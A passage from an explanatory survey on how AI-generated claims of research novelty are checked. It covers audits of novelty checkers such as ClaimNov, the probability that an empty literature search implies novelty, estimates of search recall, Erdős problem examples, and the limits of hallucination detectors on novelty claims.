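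One of the hardest disguises shows why this last step matters. The original paper was about keeping a model's training stable by limiting how much its behaviour can change from one update to the next. ClaimNov found four claims in the disguised version. The original covered three of them at level 4, and each scored just under 0.4 for novelty. The fourth, a plan to evaluate the method on both language and robotics tasks, scored 0.75. As a "problem" claim, it carried the most weight and raised the whole proposal's score to 0.52, so a cut-off of 0.5 would have let the copy through. Sonnet 4.6 identified one paper as covering all three central claims and rejected the proposal. When the original was removed from the pool, Sonnet 4.6 let the proposal pass.

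### Why one covered claim isn't enough

The claim-by-claim profile mainly prevents false alarms. Without the profile, using only the eight most similar abstracts, Sonnet 4.6 caught slightly more disguises (373 instead of 367) but rejected 11.8% of the later-published ideas instead of 1.5%. Abstracts on the same topic can easily make an idea look familiar. A list of claims makes the model consider which part of the idea each paper covers.

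It also lets a check report that part of an idea is old without rejecting the whole idea. The existing checks can't do this because they name an earlier paper only when they reject a proposal. ClaimNov kept 91 of the 100 hybrids, compared with 76 for CoI-Agent. It rejected 3% of the accepted conference papers in which a reviewer had disputed one contribution, compared with 10% for CoI-Agent and 81% for Si and colleagues' check.

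Rejecting an idea as soon as an earlier paper covers any central claim causes many false alarms. Liu and colleagues tried this rule with a separate judgement for each candidate paper. It caught all 380 disguises, but it also rejected 197 of them when the original was removed, along with 56.8% of the later-published ideas. The OpenNovelty-style check normally rejects an idea only if earlier work refutes every contribution. When one refuted contribution was enough, its false alarms rose from 11.5% to 55.8%.

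The rule fails partly because ordinary research builds on established parts. Repeated comparisons also give errors more chances to occur. If a model wrongly finds a match in 2.4% of its comparisons, and it makes 35 independent comparisons for each idea, the chance of at least one false match is

$$1 - 0.976^{35} \approx 0.57.$$

Here, one false match is enough to make a new idea look old, which is the opposite of the error that one missed feature caused in the patent example.

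ClaimNov is worse at identifying the earlier paper that a reviewer named when disputing a contribution. It ranked that paper first in only 21% of the disputed cases, whereas choosing the paper with the most similar embedding found it in 37%. Sometimes ClaimNov had not extracted the disputed contribution at all. When the dispute was about a dataset or another resource, ClaimNov extracted a resource claim in only 12 of 39 cases.

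### How far the 97% carries over

ClaimNov caught 97% of proposals that a model had deliberately copied from one paper, when that paper was in a pool of about 20. Liu and colleagues also looked at 407 ideas that Sonnet 4.6 had written in the ordinary way and that Opus 4.6 had matched to an older paper. ClaimNov rejected only 18% of these, while the version without the claim profile rejected 55%.

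Some of those matches were wrong, so a human annotator checked 15 and judged that nine of the ideas had already been done. A version of ClaimNov that used a fixed number of matches rejected one of the nine. Without the profile, Sonnet 4.6 rejected seven, along with three of the six ideas that the annotator considered new. Nine ideas is a very small sample, but this is the closest the audit comes to real use. A copy usually matches its source on every central claim, but an idea that a model has reinvented probably matches less closely, so a check that requires strong coverage would let it through.

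The false-alarm rate has a related problem because it treats all 400 later-published ideas as new. Human annotators examined 45 of them and confirmed only 28 as new. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, Liu and colleagues estimate that about 60% of the 400 were new. ClaimNov rejected two of the 28 new ideas and none of the 17 old ones, so its 1.5% false-alarm rate reflects leniency as well as accuracy. The stricter checks still do badly on the 28 confirmed ideas. Si and colleagues' check rejected 24 of them, and the first AI Scientist's rejected 11.

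ClaimNov's lead over CoI-Agent is also uncertain. The 380 disguises come from 95 papers and the 400 new ideas from 26, so the results within each group are not independent. Fourteen of CoI-Agent's 15 false alarms came from ideas based on a single paper. When Liu and colleagues accounted for this clustering, the two checks were statistically tied on the overall measure, the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. ClaimNov's advantage on the hybrids is a better reason to prefer it, although the hybrids come from the same group of ideas.

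Larger pools of papers make the task harder. ClaimNov caught 35 of the 40 disguised ideas that were hardest to recognize when the pool held 20 papers, but 28 when it held about 200. CoI-Agent caught 35 in the larger pools, but it also rejected eight of the 40 when the original paper was removed from the pool, compared with one for ClaimNov.

Sonnet 4.6 wrote the disguises and the new ideas and then judged them, and models can favour or recognise their own writing. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the final judgement with two models from other companies. The claim profile again reduced false alarms, but it also reduced the number of disguises caught. With OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the profile lowered false alarms from 25 to 1 out of 400 and catches from 319 to 287 out of 347. Overall, it did slightly worse than reading the abstracts. All the papers are in English and about AI,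 so the audit does not show how any of these checks would work in chemistry or history.

### When a simple prompt does better

*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) compared specialised novelty checks with ordinary models given only an idea and instructions for judging it. Four of the six researchers had helped build the Idea Novelty Checker, so their unfavourable result for it is more credible.

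They collected 154 ICLR 2026 submissions whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed, and 145 whose originality most had disputed and none had praised. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 154 ideas without access to any literature, and assumed that these were less novel than the praised papers. An expert compared 30 pairs without knowing which idea was which, and agreed with this assumption every time.

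The Idea Novelty Checker and the AI Scientist's check both scored lower than the cheapest version of the simple approach, by 8 to 29 points on a 100-point scale that averages the F1 scores for the two labels. These specialised checks also cost up to 32 times as much. Giving ordinary models five related abstracts helped some and made little difference to others. GPT-5.6 Sol with unlimited searches scored 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 with the standard five abstracts.

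Sternlicht and colleagues then read ten cases in which adding the abstracts had changed a correct verdict to a wrong one. In one, the model had at first judged the combination of two concepts novel, as the reviewers had. After it was given two papers that each presented one of the concepts, it called the idea "a direct combination of existing ingredients". A patent examiner is not allowed to combine documents in this way when judging novelty.

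Small changes in the instructions affected the results more than the abstracts did. In one test, GPT-5.4 chose the more novel of two ideas. One prompt mentioned that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and a second prompt left this out. The model's answers differed on 55.8% of the pairs, and its accuracy was 52.6 points lower without that information. For each pair on which the answers differed, at least one answer must be wrong, whether or not the reviewers' labels are correct.

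The instability is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a single prompt. The specialised checks' poor scores are harder to interpret, because Sternlicht and colleagues asked whether an idea was original enough for a leading conference. Reviewers often call a paper "not novel" because it is a small or obvious step, even if nobody has published it. A check that looks for an earlier version of the idea could correctly find none and still be scored as wrong. In patent terms, the test mixes novelty with non-obviousness, and a literature search is most useful for judging novelty.

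### How the same filter can reject 1% or 96%

In an audit by Liu and colleagues, the filter from Si and colleagues rejected 96% of the later-published ideas. When it ran inside the original idea generator, it removed only about 1% of proposals, and Gupta and Pruthi found close copies among the rest.

A rough calculation suggests that the model must have found matches far more often in the audit than in the original filter. If the audit's five comparisons per idea were independent, the model would have had to find a match in about 47% of them to reject 96% of the ideas. The original filter made up to ten comparisons per proposal, and a match in only 0.1% of them would have been enough to remove 1% of proposals.

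The search explains part of this. Each new idea in the audit started from one paper, and its pool consisted of papers that cited that paper or were cited by it, so the pool was small and full of closely related work. The original filter had to find relevant papers among millions, and it couldn't reject a proposal for resembling a paper that its search had missed.

The model probably matters as well. The original filter ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the audit used Sonnet 4.6, which may use a much broader definition of "the same approach". Shahid and colleagues had already found that, for identical ideas and papers, judgments made with the filter's prompt matched those of experts 78% of the time on GPT-4o and 56% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

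The proposals also differed, so nobody can yet tell how much each cause contributes to the gap. Running both models on the same proposals, once with a fixed pool and once with an open search, would separate the effect of the model from that of the search.

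## How much does a search that finds nothing prove?

How strongly an empty search supports a novelty claim depends on two probabilities. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that the idea is new. Let $r$ be the probability that the search would find earlier work if it existed, meaning that it would return the right document and the reader would recognise the idea in it.

Take 100 ideas, 50 new and 50 old, and a search with $r = 0.8$. It catches 40 of the old ideas and misses ten. If it never mistakes a new idea for an old one, it comes back empty for those ten and for all 50 new ideas. So 50 of the 60 ideas that pass are new, or 83%. In general,

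$$P(\text{new} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-r)}.$$

| $p$ before the search | $r$ | Probability of being new after an empty search |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.56 |

The first and third rows describe the same search. In the third, 80 of the 100 ideas are old, and the search misses 16 of them. Those 16 make up almost half of the 36 ideas that pass.

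An empty search multiplies the odds that an idea is new by $1/(1-r)$, which is five when $r = 0.8$ but only two when $r = 0.5$. To be 95% sure that an idea is new, you need an $r$ of about 0.95 if you start from $p = 0.5$, and almost 0.99 if you start from $p = 0.2$.

Past cases give some idea of $p$. In the Aletheia study, people later found earlier solutions to three of the eight problems for which Aletheia had produced a correct argument of its own. Something like 0.5 or 0.6 is therefore a reasonable starting point for a machine's answer to an obscure Erdős problem. That estimate would be far too low for most of the 68 problems in *FrontierMath Erdős*, which Bloom picked from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty, and which mathematicians have mostly studied for decades. If $p$ is 0.99, an empty search with $r = 0.5$ raises it only to 0.995, so nearly all the confidence comes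 from the specialists who had already been looking.

### Searching the same index twice

If a search with $r = 0.6$ finds nothing, a second search can catch some of what the first missed. Two independent searches would both miss an old idea only 16% of the time, for a combined $r$ of 0.84. The combined $r$ is likely to be lower for two searches of the same index, which aren't independent because neither can find a document that the index lacks.

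Suppose the index holds a share $c$ of the documents that matter, and each search has a probability $s$ of finding one that is there. Even if the searches are otherwise independent, $n$ of them give

$$r_n = c\,\bigl(1 - (1-s)^n\bigr).$$

With $c = 0.8$ and $s = 0.75$, $r$ is 0.6 for one search and 0.75 for two, rather than the 0.84 it would be if their misses were independent. More searches can't raise $r$ above 0.8. Starting from $p = 0.5$, a hundred empty searches would leave the probability of novelty at 0.83.

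Different search methods can also miss the same documents, even when the index contains them. Wang and colleagues checked that their index of about a million patents and 52,000 papers contained every document the examiners had cited. They gave a small agent, which they had trained for patent search, three tools: keyword search, a ranking by shared words, and a comparison of embeddings. The agent's searches returned 38.7% of the cited documents with all three tools and 37.2% with embeddings alone. The agent had at most 50 steps per case, which may have been too few to use each tool well, but the extra tools evidently missed most of the same documents. A second search is more informative if it covers a different index or is run by someone who would describe the idea in different words.

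### Why searches miss the documents that matter

An earlier document that describes the idea in the same words is easy to find, and the inventor often already knows about it. The documents that overturn a novelty claim late are mostly harder to find than average, so a search's average recall overstates its chance of finding them.

Vocabulary is the most familiar obstacle. *Evaluating Prior Art Search with Large Language Models* (Chikkamath, Andersson and Endres, 2026) gives the example of a "wireless power transfer system", which earlier patents may call "inductive charging", "contactless energy transmission" or "resonant coupling". Inventors sometimes vary their terms deliberately to make an invention look further from the prior art. A patent may also introduce "a heat-resistant composite material" once and then write only "the material", so a tool that compares isolated passages can miss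 what a later passage is about.

The sentence that disproves a novelty claim can also be a small part of a document about something else. The answer to Erdős problem 1089 was in a remark, and abstracts generally leave out remarks. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier retrieval-based novelty checks for comparing only titles and abstracts, which lack the technical detail. Reading full texts later helps only with documents whose abstracts already looked relevant.

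Other documents are out of reach altogether. In patent law, a disclosure in any language counts as prior art, but a search in English will usually miss a Chinese examination question. Paywalls hide the full text of many papers, and some theses exist only on a library shelf. Benchmarks tend to leave such cases out. *PaperAsk* (2025), which tests how reliably models find and read papers, uses only freely available ones so that any failure can be attributed to the model. That is sensible for comparing models, but the scores don't include the misses that paywalls cause.

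Unpublished work can falsify only the claim that nobody had thought of the idea, which no search of the literature could support anyway.

### Recall in recent tests

Several groups have measured how much of the relevant literature AI agents find. In *PatEx-Gym*, Wang and colleagues compared the documents agents found with those American examiners had cited. Pan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *ScholarQuest*, tested paper searches on more than 1,000 computer-science topics. *TaxoBench* (2026) compared the papers found by "deep research" agents, which search and write reports on their own, with those experts had cited. The last column of the table gives the formula's result when each recall figure is treated as $r$ and $p = 0.5$.

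| Test | Best result | Recall | Probability of being new after an empty search |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PatEx-Gym* | Cited documents that the search returned | 48.7% | 0.66 |
| *PatEx-Gym* | Cited documents that the agent used in its report | 32.4% | 0.60 |
| *ScholarQuest* | Relevant papers among all results | 35.2% | 0.61 |
| *TaxoBench* | Expert-cited papers, newer agents | 25.1% | 0.57 |

Both *PatEx-Gym* results are for Claude Opus 5. After a search returns a document, the model has to decide whether to open it, and Opus opened only 35.6% of the cited documents. So it missed more of them by not opening search results than by misjudging what it had read. It also gained little from planning its own searches. It found 45.7% of the cited patents within its first 100 results, while PatEmbed-Large, an embedding model made for patents, found 46.0% without an agent.

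These figures are only a rough guide to $r$. Benchmark scores count every relevant document found, but a novelty check may need only one. In *PatEx-Gym*, examiners cited about three documents per application. If each of them alone would defeat the claim, an agent that missed two could still reach the right answer. Often, though, each cited document discloses only part of the invention, so finding one isn't enough.

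The lists used as answer keys are also flawed. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) found that a system's recall of the papers humans had cited often disagreed with a separate rating of how relevant its results were, partly because researchers cited people close to them in the co-author network. A system gets no credit for finding an equally relevant paper by a stranger.

Scores can also be too high. Chikkamath and colleagues examined a patent-search contest that the US patent office ran on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. The contest counted as correct the documents that a model had rated most similar to a given patent. Entrants could get extremely high scores by exploiting this and the rules for counting words in a query. A high score obtained this way would be no reason to trust a search that finds nothing.

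### Estimating the recall of a particular search

Someone who has just run a search needs to know the recall of that search rather than a benchmark average. One way to estimate it is to plant a document and see whether the search finds it. Liu and colleagues did this with disguised papers, but their pools were so small that they mainly tested whether a check could recognise a copy that took almost no searching to find. Gupta and Pruthi's experiment with disguised papers comes closer to measuring $r$, because the models had to find the originals through Semantic Scholar. They caught 51% and 69% of the copies. With $p = 0.5$, an empty result from those searches would mean a 67% or 76% chance, respectively, that the idea was new.

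An easier version tests the search on papers the searcher already knows. *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance* (2024), a literature review, tested its query on 15 known studies and found 14 of them, or 93%, above the customary pass mark of 80%. A broader query found all 15 but returned 69 times as many results, so the reviewers kept the narrower one. With a sample this small, a search with a true recall of 75% would still find at least 14 of the 15 about 8% of the time. Studies that researchers already know are also likely to be easier to find than others.

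For patents, examiners' citations provide a list of known documents, chosen by a trained person for a legal purpose. The list can be incomplete, because an examiner who has one good document needn't cite another that is just as good. Knappich and colleagues found that only 19% of the passages cited in European search reports reappeared in the examiners' written opinions, largely because the reports merge references for several claims and cite long ranges of paragraphs. A tool's measured recall of passages can therefore depend heavily on which of the two records it is scored against. If the tool and the examiner both missed a document, neither record can be used to detect the omission.

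When software sorts documents for a lawsuit, lawyers can read a random sample of those it rejected to estimate how many relevant ones it missed. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) applied the same idea to a literature review. A second reader went through 122 of 591 rejected papers and found seven that belonged in the review. From this, the reviewers estimated that about 21 more remained among the papers nobody had reread, and that their screening had kept 98.6% of the eligible papers their searches returned. They add that this figure doesn't account for papers the searches never returned.

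Sampling the documents that a search didn't return works for a lawsuit because the collection is finite and the relevant documents in it aren't too rare. It's nearly useless for checking a novelty claim. If one decisive paper is among a million that the search didn't return, a random sample of 1,000 of them has a 0.1% chance of including it.

The last method compares two independent searches. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, apply this to literature searches. If searchers A and B find $N_A$ and $N_B$ relevant papers, with $N_{AB}$ on both lists, the estimated total is

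$$N \approx \frac{N_A N_B}{N_{AB}}.$$

Suppose A stops after finding 12 relevant papers and B stops after finding 10, and 8 papers are on both lists. A found 8 of B's 10 papers, which suggests that A's recall is 80%. If so, A's 12 papers are 80% of all the relevant papers, so there should be 15. A and B found 14 different papers between them, which leaves one missing.

With numbers this small, the estimate is uncertain. Webster and Kemp's exact formula for searches that stop at a set number gives an average of 2.5 missing papers, with a standard deviation of 2.9. If only two papers had been on both lists, the simple formula would have given a total of 60, and a third would have reduced it to 40.

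A more serious problem is that the method assumes every paper is equally easy to find. If the example also included five papers that neither searcher could have found, perhaps because they are in Japanese, the true total would be 20 but the estimate would still be 15. Estimates from two searches that use the same model or the same index will often be too low, because both searches find the same easy papers and miss the same hard ones. *Citation Analysis with Mark-and-Recapture* (2015) proposes using such estimates to decide when to stop searching, and they are better than intuition for that, but a low estimate of how many papers are missing is only weak evidence that few are.

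Capture-recapture also can't be applied directly to earlier versions of the idea if both searches find none, because all three numbers are then zero and the formula's result is undefined. The searchers have to count related papers instead and assume that an earlier version of the idea would be about as easy to find as those. The test with 15 known studies relies on the same assumption, which is doubtful for the reasons already given.

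### Erdős problem 728

Since no method gives a firm value for $r$, the wording of a novelty claim has to allow for the possibility that the search missed earlier work. Erdős problem 728 is an example. It asks how large $a + b - n$ can be if $a!\,b!$ divides $n!\,(a+b-n)!$, where $n!$ is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $n$. In January 2026, Kevin Barreto used GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle to produce a Lean proof that $a + b - n$ can be as large as any chosen multiple of $\log n$, even when $a$ and $b$ are both well below $n$. His first attempt had answered a different reading of the vaguely worded problem, and participants in the Erdős Problems forum agreed on the intended version before accepting the second.

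A forum member called KoishiChan then looked for an earlier solution. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) explains that KoishiChan had often found earlier literature for problems that AI had supposedly solved first. This time the search found nothing. Nobody has quantified KoishiChan's recall, but a record of successes on the same kind of problem is about the best possible informal evidence of a high $r$. Sothanaphan still writes that it is "of course possible that such literature exists", and reports only that nobody had found any at the time of writing. Tao similarly announced the result as new "to the best of our knowledge", and mentioned that people had found similar results with similar proofs.

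Sothanaphan also names the closest earlier work, a 2015 paper in which Carl Pomerance showed that, for any fixed $k$, $n + k$ divides the central binomial coefficient $\binom{2n}{n}$ for almost all $n$. The new proof uses the same general approach, but lets $k$ grow with $n$ and replaces $n + k$ with a more complicated divisor.

The comparison soon proved useful. Five days after the Lean proof, Pomerance told the forum that a similar result should follow from modifying the 2015 argument, and then wrote a note proving it. The note came too late to be prior art, so Sothanaphan and Tao had nothing to retract, but it suggests that the AI's step beyond the 2015 paper was short. In patent terms, the result still looks novel, and the harder question is whether it was obvious. A reader told only that "no prior solution exists" would have had no warning that it might be.

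### What a supported statement contains

Sothanaphan's account is a better model for wording than for record-keeping, because it names the searcher but not the databases or queries. A fuller statement for an improved version of the three-feature text classifier, one that can assign labels absent from its training data, might read:

> On 3 March 2026 we searched Semantic Scholar and Google Patents for documents made public before that date, using the 14 queries listed below. We read the 40 closest in full. The closest is a spam filter that converts text into tokens and uses a neural network to assign labels. It can assign only labels that appeared in its training data, whereas our method can assign others. The same queries found nine of the ten relevant papers we already knew. We did not search theses or documents in languages other than English. We found no earlier description of our method,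 but one may exist.

A reader checking the 14 queries might notice that they omit "zero-shot classification", a common name for assigning unseen labels. The test on known papers gives a rough idea of the search's recall, and the list of omissions shows where to search next.

The closest document found is the most useful detail to report. With it, a specialist can check the stated difference in a few minutes without repeating the search. It also helps show whether the search looked in the right place. A new text classifier should have closely related predecessors, so if the closest document found were about image compression, the most likely explanation would be a bad search.

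## Which methods detect unsupported statements, and do they work on claims of novelty?

An unsupported novelty claim is easy to detect if the model's log shows that it never searched. If there is no log, or the log shows only a weak search, readers need another way to decide how far to trust the claim. Researchers have built many hallucination detectors, mostly for statements that a document could confirm. No document can confirm a novelty claim, and this causes different problems for different detectors.

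### Asking a model whether an idea is new

The method that takes the least work is to describe the idea to a model and ask for a verdict. Gupta and Pruthi's work on copied proposals suggested that models recognise few old ideas from memory. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared models' verdicts on research questions with those of experts. Research questions are easier to judge than full proposals because they don't specify a method.

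Researchers used language models to reconstruct 1,434 questions that 746 recent computer-science papers had addressed. For each question, six models read the earlier works behind it and each wrote five questions of their own. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored all the questions for originality, non-obviousness and how well they addressed a gap in the literature. When the judges scored questions separately, both judges rated GPT-5.5's best question as less obvious than the paper's question in 27% of cases. When they saw the questions side by side, the figure rose to 49%.

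For 50 cases, two experts also compared GPT-5.5's best question with the authors', without knowing which was which.

| Judge of non-obviousness | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts remarked that many of the model's questions were narrow and stayed close to the papers it had read. The judges had not counted this narrowness against novelty, but when asked about it directly, they found the authors' question less tied to its sources in 82% and 90% of the same 50 cases.

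However, the experts weren't checking whether anybody had asked the questions before, and they agreed with each other in only 60% of cases. The authors' questions also had an advantage because the model that reconstructed them worked from the finished paper. The study is good evidence that these judges value different things from experts, but it doesn't measure how often the judges mistake an old idea for a new one.

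*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) compared a model's novelty ratings with later research. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 200 ideas on ten AI topics, half using papers from before June 2023 and half using only the topic's name. Qwen3-32B rated their novelty from 1 to 10. Jiang looked for similar papers among 27,589 published between June 2023 and December 2025, and scored each idea by the citations and publication venue of its best match. Ideas with no match scored zero.

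Among the ideas based on earlier papers, higher novelty ratings correlated with lower scores (−0.29). The correlation for the other 100 ideas was −0.14, which could be due to chance. Jiang concludes that models overvalue ideas that merely sound novel.

The experiment is weak evidence for that claim, though it may be true. An idea unlike anything published before or after June 2023 is new but would score zero, so even a perfect judge of novelty could produce a negative correlation. Jiang acknowledges that the method favours ideas close to published work. Llama's training data also extend to December 2023, six months into the test period. They may therefore include IP-Adapter, a widely cited paper from August 2023 that matched one of the successful ideas.

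A model's verdict may also depend on how authors describe their work. In Kousha and Thelwall's October 2026 study, ChatGPT gave higher scores to abstracts with novelty phrases, mostly for originality. It had only the titles and abstracts, so it couldn't check the phrases against the full papers. In health and life sciences, abstracts with a novelty phrase scored 0.116 points higher for originality, 0.023 higher for significance and 0.002 higher for rigour. The difference was largest for originality in 30 of 34 fields.

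ChatGPT may be accepting authors' claims, or the papers may be more original. Experiments that change only the wording can separate these explanations. Kousha and Thelwall describe one in which Kaneko repeatedly paraphrased the abstracts of 640 manuscripts that conferences had not accepted, while trying to preserve their meaning. Three models then rated the papers higher, but they were rating overall quality, not novelty.

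Giving the judge related papers doesn't necessarily make it stricter. In *Is this Idea Novel?*, models received an idea, its related works and a scoring guide, and none correctly identified any idea in the lowest category, "not novel". The best average F1 score was 17.2 out of 100, while random guessing among five equally common categories would score about 20. Other model judges are far too strict, as Liu and colleagues' audit showed.

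### Asking the same question several times

A model that doesn't know a fact will often give a different answer each time it is asked. SelfCheckGPT (2023) uses this to detect hallucinations. As *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, the model first answers with randomness turned off, then several more times with it turned on. The detector splits the first answer into sentences and compares each one with the other answers. If the other answers contradict a sentence or don't repeat it, that sentence is probably a hallucination.

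Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning, so that "4 May" and "the fourth of May" count as the same answer. Two answers belong to one group if each entails the other. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the best-known version to Farquhar and colleagues in 2024. If a share $p_c$ of the answers falls into group $c$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c.$$

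If a model gives ten answers for a person's birthday, $H = \log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ when they are all different and $H = 0$ when they are all the same.

Researchers usually measure such detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.88 for semantic entropy with one model on trivia questions. On medical questions, the AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.77, depending on the model.

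Newer detectors combine more signals. *BEACON* (2026) uses 31, including semantic entropy and whether an answer stays the same under paraphrase. Its best run scored 0.82, against 0.60 for semantic entropy alone and 0.58 for an approximation of SelfCheckGPT on the same benchmark. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets and found that their effectiveness depends on the task and the model, which makes the low score for semantic entropy less surprising.

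These methods are likely to fail on novelty claims. Suppose you ask a model ten times whether "Micro-batching for energy-efficient SGD" is new, and it answers yes every time in different words. All ten answers fall into one group, so $H = 0$ and the detector does not flag the claim, although it is false. Now suppose you ask about an idea that really is new, and the model says "new" six times and "not new" four times. Then $H \approx 0.97$, almost the maximum of 1 for two possible answers, so the detector flags the claim that the idea is new, although it is true.

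The same thing happens with ordinary facts. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated errors that a model repeated in all 15 further answers from errors that varied. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones. The low scores follow almost by definition, since a repeated error has an entropy of zero and no correct answer can have less. More worryingly, larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, or slightly more. Ganesh and Shokri (2026) similarly conclude in *Rethinking Hallucinations* that such techniques "detect consistency, not correctness".

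A second model can help detect repeated errors, because different models tend to repeat different ones. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same one 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read each answer, and trained a small classifier on that model's internal activity. Combining this classifier with a similar one for the first model raised the AUROC on Qwen2.5-14B's repeated trivia errors from 0.85 to 0.93.

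None of these studies tested novelty claims, and checking a model's answer with a second model may work less well for those. Two models trained on the same research abstracts have probably both learned to call ideas novel, and both may have missed the same obscure paper. Asking one model the same question several times could be more useful for checking the references that accompany a novelty claim. If the model names a different paper as the closest prior work each time, it has probably invented some of those papers.

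### Looking for a source for each statement

Another group of detectors splits a text into single statements and looks for a source that supports each one. *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) names two influential examples. FActScore (2023) checks statements against a chosen body of knowledge, and SAFE (2024) checks them against search results.

Checking claims against source records can work well when the evidence exists. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) took 129 numerical claims from papers written by AI agents and gave them to Claude Opus 5.5, along with the closest matching entries from the agents' files. The model recognised 97% of the claims that the files supported, and 89% of the claims it accepted were supported.

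But these tools look for a passage that supports a statement, and a passage can only refute a novelty claim, by showing that the idea already existed. A checker that rejects every statement without a source will therefore reject all novelty claims, including the true ones. It could instead accept every statement it finds no evidence against, but then it would accept false novelty claims whenever its search missed the prior work.

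To check a claim such as "nobody had used micro-batching to cut the energy cost of training recommender systems", the tool should therefore look for support for the opposite statement, that somebody had, rather than for the claim itself. If it finds an earlier document that discloses the idea, the novelty claim is false. If it doesn't, the right verdict is "no earlier disclosure found". ClaimNov and the other checks based on retrieved papers already work this way.

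An ordinary checker can go wrong in two more ways. It might find the sentence "we present the first method for this task" in a paper and count it as support, even though it is only another novelty claim. It might also split the claim too finely. "The first use of micro-batching to save energy in recommender systems" contains three familiar elements, and a tool that looks up each one separately will find them in different papers, but the single-document rule requires all three to appear in one paper.

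Ordinary checking still works on the statements that accompany a novelty claim. For example, "The closest earlier system can't assign unseen labels" concerns one document, so a passage in that document can confirm or refute it.

### Scoring reviewers' statements about novelty

Phan and colleagues' benchmark, PRISM, applies statement-by-statement checking to what reviewers write about a paper's novelty. They used it to score reviews that people and five automated systems wrote of 600 machine-learning conference papers.

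A small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, extracts the novelty statements from each review, and Semantic Scholar supplies possible earlier work. Papers published after the submission year don't count. The model then compares each statement with the title and abstract of each retrieved paper and scores how well the paper supports it:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| +2 | supported |
| +1 | overstated |
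| 0 | ambiguous |
| −1 | understated |
| −2 | unsupported |

Oddly, a reviewer gains a point for overstating and loses one for understating.

The statement's score is an average over the three most relevant papers, weighted by relevance. Suppose they score +2, +1 and −1, with relevance 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. The result is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 1}{0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5} = 0.95.$$

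PRISM averages the scores of all the statements in a review and rescales the average to between 0 and 1. A review with only this statement would score $(0.95 + 2)/4 \approx 0.74$.

Human reviews averaged 0.802 and the automated systems between 0.769 and 0.854. SEA scored highest, and it called the work novel in 83% of its statements, compared with 62% for human reviewers. Phan and colleagues don't conclude that SEA judges novelty better. Statements that something is new scored higher for every kind of reviewer, because the method treats them as supported whenever the search finds no close match. A statement that something is not new gets full support only if the search finds the earlier paper. Reviewers who readily call work novel can therefore score higher on PRISM, and a worse search may even raise their scores.

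The search was poor, recovering only 34% of the works that reviewers had cited. Auditors judged the retrieved evidence sufficient for just 17% of the statements. The search also retrieved the paper under review for 56% to 70% of the reviews, depending on the system. Removing that paper lowered every system's score by about 0.07, so some of the support for a paper's novelty had come from the paper itself. Extraction was also weak, since only 42% of the extracted statements were valid novelty claims.

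Experts who rescored statements from 30 papers scored within one point of the model 75% of the time, but that isn't a demanding standard on a five-point scale. Their weighted kappa with the model was only 0.345. The ranking of the systems changed when Phan and colleagues reran the same prompts, although SEA came first with all three models they used as judges. PRISM is a useful attempt to hold reviewers to evidence, but its novelty scores are too unreliable for judging whether a particular statement is true.

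### Comparing a claim with the paper's own methods

Some novelty claims fail because the paper doesn't do what its introduction promises, and a reader can check for this without looking at any other paper. *Do Methods Support the Claims?* (Ballakuraya, Mahyari and Srinivasan, July 2026) introduced a way to automate this check.

In one method, GPT-4o extracts the novelty claims from a paper's introduction. For each claim, it searches the methods section for the algorithm, training procedure or other mechanism that would make the claim true, and flags the claim if it finds none. It then writes a review under four headings: novelty, methodology, clarity and other issues. These headings are derived from 786 human reviews of 182 conference papers.

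In one example, a paper claims the "first scalable and reliable method" for automatically generating one kind of training data. Its methods section describes such a method, which runs small test programs to check whether a model has followed an instruction. The generated review accepts that the paper contains this method but notes that programmers' tools had already used similar feedback. A human reviewer had made much the same objection.

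Ballakuraya and colleagues tested the system on 20 papers. Four scientists rated how far each generated review raised the same concerns as the human reviews, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (the same). The average was 3.29, with those who had more reviewing experience giving an average of 3.75 and the others 2.83. By an automatic measure of similarity, the system's comments on novelty matched the human ones more closely than its comments under any other heading did.

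This tests whether the system's comments resemble those of human reviewers, not whether the claims it flags are unsupported. The human reviewers could have been wrong, or could have based their concerns on papers the system never read. A direct test would take papers with well-supported claims, remove the relevant part of the methods, and check whether the system flags those claims.

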